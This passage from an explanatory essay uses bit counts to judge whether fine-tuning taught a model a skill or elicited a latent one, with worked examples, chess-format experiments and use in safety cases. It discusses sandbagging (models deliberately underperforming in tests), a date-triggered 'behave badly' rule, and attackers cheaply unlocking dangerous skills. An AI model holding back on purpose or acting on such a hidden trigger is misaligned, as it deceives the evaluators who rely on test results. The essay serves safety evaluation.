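The evidence therefore somewhat favors the view that the demonstrations elicited a skill the model already had, but it comes mostly from experiments other than *s1* and *LIMO*. A direct test would replace the outside solutions with ones the starting model wrote itself. If a curator picked the best of 16 attempts at each of the 817 problems, the choices would supply at most 4 bits per problem, or 3,268 bits in all, instead of the millions in the outside solutions. A similar gain in scores would show that the outside solutions had contributed little the model lacked. A much smaller gain would be harder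 to interpret, because the outside solutions may have contained new methods, or the model may have written too few good long solutions for the curator to find.

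## What a bit count allows an evaluator to conclude

To judge whether one fine-tuning run taught a skill or elicited it, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the bits training supplied and a lower limit on the bits the skill requires. Depending on the run, the upper limit can come from the surprisal of the training labels, the entropy of the rewards, the length of the grader or the storage in the trained parameters. Each limit that applies is valid by itself, so the evaluator can use the smallest. EDL can't serve as the upper limit, because it can be far smaller than the number of bits the data contained.

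### Why the inference works in one direction

The comparison is a subtraction:

bits already in the starting model ≥ bits the skill needs − bits training supplied

If a skill needs 4,000 bits and training supplied 400, the starting model already had at least 3,600 bits, or 90% of the skill. If training supplied 10,000 bits, the same subtraction gives a negative number, which is no use as a lower bound. The starting model may have lacked the skill completely, or it may have had all of it and used three of the 10,000 bits to select it.

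A large bit count alone never shows that fine-tuning taught a model a skill. The evaluator also needs evidence that the starting model lacked the skill, and the clearest evidence is that the information didn't exist when that model was trained. If someone draws 1,000 ten-digit numbers at random today and the model recites them after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning taught them. For most skills, the evaluator has only a record of failed attempts to elicit the skill from the starting model, which is much weaker evidence.

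A successful run also puts an upper limit on how much information the starting model lacked, however large the skill is. If 400 bits of training produced the skill, the model was at most 400 bits short of it, because anyone with the same model, inputs and training procedure could get the same result from those 400 bits. Whether to call the skill latent depends on how many bits it would take to produce without the starting model.

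### Estimating the size of a skill

Arbitrary facts take a minimum number of bits to describe. A random digit takes 3.32 bits, so a list of 1,000 random ten-digit numbers takes about 33,200. Very few such lists have a much shorter description, because there are fewer than 2^L descriptions shorter than L bits. When L is well below 33,200, there are far more possible lists than that. The chance that a random list can be described in at least 20 fewer bits than its full length is below one in a million.

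Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 50 entries from a directory of 1,000 such numbers, and the model then gives the other 950 correctly. The 50 entries supply about 1,660 bits, but the other 950 take about 31,600. The starting model must therefore have already contained those 950 numbers, provided that the prompts didn't contain them.

The limit needs adjusting if the numbers have a pattern or the model makes mistakes. If every number starts with the same three digits, each carries only 23 bits. If the model gets 600 of the 1,000 right, the evaluator can credit it with about 19,000 bits, which is 600 × 33.2 bits minus the roughly 970 bits needed to specify which 600 are right.

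A short procedure can produce endless answers, so its bit count does not limit how many questions a model can answer with it. The length of a working program shows how many bits are enough to describe the procedure, but the evaluator needs to know how many are necessary. A 500-byte program takes 4,000 bits at 8 bits per byte. A reader who knows the programming language can predict much of the code, so the same program might take only 2 bits per character, or 1,000 bits in total. A description in English might be shorter still. For a number puzzle, "fill in one cell at a time and go back when you get stuck" might take 60 bits, and it could be enough for a reader who already knows how to search systematically.

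The evaluator can try out such explanations on a reference model that has similar general knowledge but is known to lack the skill. Each one that works lowers the estimate of the skill's size. Using the starting model as the reference would make the argument circular, because a short hint might work only because the skill was already latent. If the reference model is smaller or older, the estimate may be too high for a large model, which would make the evaluator too quick to call the skill latent. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold.

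Many practical skills combine a procedure with arbitrary facts, and the facts alone can give a usable lower limit on the bits the skill requires. In a foreign language, for instance, the 2,000-word vocabulary from the earlier example takes 40,000 bits, without counting grammar.

### Three runs and one procedure

Suppose a model can't solve a new kind of number puzzle before fine-tuning but solves it reliably afterwards. The shortest known program that solves the puzzle is 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits. The table compares three ways the developer might have trained the model.

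| Training | Most bits it could supply | Compared with the program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labels for four-option questions | 400 | one tenth | latent, if the procedure really needs much more than 400 bits |
| 10,000 pass-or-fail episodes | 10,000 | 2.5 times | open |
| 1,000 worked traces of 5,000 tokens, at 0.5 bits per token | 2.5 million | 625 times | open |

The 400-bit limit for the labels holds even if the starting model is confidently wrong and the total in the training log is higher, because Alice can always send Bob a letter in 2 bits without using the model. The verdict still depends on the procedure's size, and the 60-bit sentence above would overturn it. The verdict also assumes that the questions don't explain the method, since the 400 bits don't include information in the inputs. A model can do well on four-option questions by ruling out answers that break an obvious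 rule, which takes far fewer bits than solving the puzzle, so the evaluator should ask for complete solutions.

The most useful control is to train the reference model on the same 200 labels. If it learns to solve the puzzle equally well, either the procedure takes fewer than 400 bits or the questions themselves revealed it, and whether fine-tuning taught the skill remains undecided. Another control is to shuffle the answer letters. If the score still rises by as much, the correct answers did not cause the gain.

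Even a sound finding that a skill was latent doesn't show that the model was holding back on purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that had been trained to underperform in tests. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored their full performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models without that training. A sudden gain from one example is therefore poor evidence of deliberate underperformance.

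The evaluator can lower the limit for the 10,000 episodes by using the success rate. Suppose the model solved 2% of puzzles in its first 9,000 attempts and improved only in the last 1,000. A reward at a 2% success rate carries 0.14 bits on average, so the first 9,000 attempts supplied about 1,270 bits and the last 1,000 supplied at most 1,000. The total, about 2,300 bits, is below 4,000, but the true size of the procedure could easily be half the program's length, so the gap is too small to rely on. A fixed program can also check the puzzles, so the model could have worked out part of the method through practice, as in self-play.

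A better control is to sample 1,000 attempts before training. Random guessing would almost never produce a complete correct solution, so if about 20 attempts succeed, the starting model could already solve some puzzles and training mainly made it more reliable. If none succeeds, the skill may still have been latent, but the evidence that training taught it is stronger.

The conclusion about the traces is the most secure of the three because it depends only on an upper limit on the procedure's size. The procedure takes no more than 4,000 bits, and the traces could carry up to 2.5 million. Most of those 2.5 million bits probably went to wording, but the evaluator can't tell from the total how many described the method.

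For a more informative verdict, the evaluator has to repeat the training with a lower limit. Training only 100 parameters at 16 bits each would limit the information the model could gain to 1,600 bits. If the model still learned to solve the puzzles, it was at most 1,600 bits short of the skill. The evaluator could also teach the procedure to a copy of the model beforehand, as in the multiplication experiment, and then train both models on the traces. If the original needed about as few bits as the copy, it probably already had the skill.

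The code developed by Qiu and colleagues might lower the limit without restricting the parameters. In it, a student copy of the model trains on those of its own texts that a teacher, trained on the real traces, selects. If D is the disagreement between the two at one training step, measured in bits as their relative entropy, the expected cost of that step is at most

D + 2 log₂(1 + D) + 5.21 bits

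With ten traces per step, the run has 100 steps. If D averaged 20 bits, which is only a guess, each step would take at most 34 bits and the whole run at most 3,400. If the student then solved the puzzles, we would know that the starting model was at most about 3,400 bits short of the skill, instead of at most 2.5 million. But with one trace per step, the fixed 5.21 bits per step would add up to 5,210 bits, more than the whole program. Unfamiliar wording in the traces would also increase D. Calculating the code takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

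If the model fails under any of these restrictions, the evaluator still can't tell whether fine-tuning taught it the skill. An update may be too small for the training method to find the skill, and a student may learn less than its teacher.

### The same chess games in two formats

Training can fail to bring out a skill even when the data contains the right information. In 2024, for example, researchers gave the chat version of GPT-3.5 positions from chess games and asked for the next move. In one format, the prompt contained the whole game so far as a single block of standard chess notation. In the other, the moves alternated between user and assistant messages.

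Before fine-tuning, the model made illegal moves about 5% of the time with the best prompt and slightly more than 25% of the time with the worst prompt that still reliably produced a move. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy for each prompt, using the best of several sampled moves as the training target. The copies trained on single-block prompts converged and often chose the same move. The copies trained on alternating messages improved less and still made illegal moves more often. Even after fine-tuning, they matched the moves of the fine-tuned single-block copies less often than the original model did with single-block prompts.

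A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so identifying one takes about 5 bits in either format. The two formats gave the model nearly the same information about chess, but it learned to use that information better in one of them. An evaluator who tried only the alternating format would have underestimated what GPT-3.5 could do. None of the fine-tuned copies matched a related model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which made illegal moves in about 0.1% to 0.25% of positions.

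A follow-up with GPT-4o mini found a similar effect on how far a skill carries over. The researcher trained copies of the model to classify 256 tweets as positive or negative after a vague instruction to "evaluate" the text. Some copies were trained to answer in a natural code, either "Positive" and "Negative" or 1 and 0. Others were trained to answer in a less natural one, either 0 for positive and 1 for negative or the words "Horizontal" and "Vertical". In every code, each label conveys at most 1 bit about its tweet, so the 256 labels convey at most 256 bits. All the copies could classify French tweets, but only those trained with the natural codes learned to give the opposite answer when told to.

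Both experiments are small and don't show that the gaps would persist with more data or different training settings. GPT-3.5 had probably seen huge numbers of games in standard notation, so chess may be unusually sensitive to format. Still, the results are reason enough for an evaluator to try several formats before treating a failed run as evidence that a skill is absent. Outsiders who each try a different format may find one that works better than the evaluator's.

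### Using the verdict in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a developer can deploy a model without unacceptable risk. Redwood Research separates two questions that elicitation can answer there. One is how dangerous people could make the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. The other is how dangerous the model could become without anyone modifying it, if something in deployment brought out behaviour that the tests missed.

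Whether a skill was latent matters most for predicting how the unmodified model will behave. The right prompt or situation might bring out a latent skill, but if the evaluator taught the puzzle to a test copy, the deployed model still can't solve it. A developer doesn't need to settle this if even the copy trained on 2.5 million bits is harmless, because that copy's score is a cautious upper limit for the deployed model. If the copy reaches a dangerous score, the developer has to show that the evaluator's fine-tuning supplied the dangerous part.

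If evaluators are worried about what people could do with the model, the important questions are who could supply the missing bits and what resources they would need. According to Redwood Research, judging this kind of elicitation depends on whether the evaluators are more capable than the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the likely lone attackers combined. If such a team succeeds with 200 multiple-choice labels, a lone attacker who can fine-tune the model might well succeed too. Answering 200 questions at a minute each takes less than three and a half hours, and it makes no difference to the attacker whether those answers taught the skill or elicited it. Donoway and colleagues suggest that when a small amount of information can unlock a broad skill, computing power may be the main barrier.

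The cost of a bit varies enormously with its source. The following figures assume simple prices, for scale:

| Source of the training information | Most bits supplied | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 attempts checked by a program | 10,000 | almost nothing, apart from computation |
| 10,000 attempts, each checked by a $100 laboratory test | 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1,000 traces by an expert, at two hours each and $100 an hour | 2.5 million | $200,000 |
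| 1,000 traces from another model that has the skill, at $10 per million tokens | 2.5 million | $50 |

A skill that needs millions of bits can be easy to teach if another available model already has it, while a few thousand bits can be hard to obtain if each one takes a laboratory test. An evaluator whose safety case relies on the difficulty of teaching a skill therefore has to identify the easiest source of the needed information that an attacker could use, because a high bit count alone doesn't show that teaching the skill would be hard.

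Bit counts can also help evaluators who test for deliberate underperformance and don't want to teach the dangerous task. Training only on other tasks may not correct underperformance on that one. In an example from Redwood Research, ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. If collusion fell in the test half, a model that holds back only on collusion would not be corrected.

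An evaluator could instead train on the dangerous task itself but supply fewer bits than learning the skill requires. Redwood Research argues that getting a model to stop holding back should take few examples, because "do not sandbag" (do not underperform on purpose) is a simple rule. It also offers a plausible guess that if little information separates the test from deployment, a few examples might be enough to make the model behave the same way in both. If a skill takes 40,000 bits to learn, a few hundred bits of labels might stop the model from holding back but would be far too few to teach the skill. This approach doesn't work for a tiny skill. The rule "behave badly only when the date 2024 appears" fits in one sentence, so almost any useful training signal could teach it.

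A failed run on a limited budget is much weaker evidence for a safety case than a successful one, and chess formats are only one reason. Redwood Research notes that evaluators may have too few demonstrations by people because these are expensive, and that a model may do best with a strategy people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training a model to imitate people could therefore leave its best performance hidden. The developer can support the claim that the method works by using it to recover known skills from several models that hide them in different ways.

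Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning to elicit a skill, even when it succeeds, doesn't estimate what a model could gain from tools, from software that lets it act as an agent, or from very large fine-tuning runs that teach new skills. A safety case needs separate arguments about people who have the resources to use these.

The easiest way to supply the missing bits can also change after the evaluation, for instance when a new model that has the skill becomes available. Redwood Research proposes that developers treat deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeat the evaluation as methods improve. That works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still restrict it. Once the weights are public, the developer would have to anticipate everything the machine-learning research community might do with them, and Redwood Research doubts that any evaluation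 team could do this.
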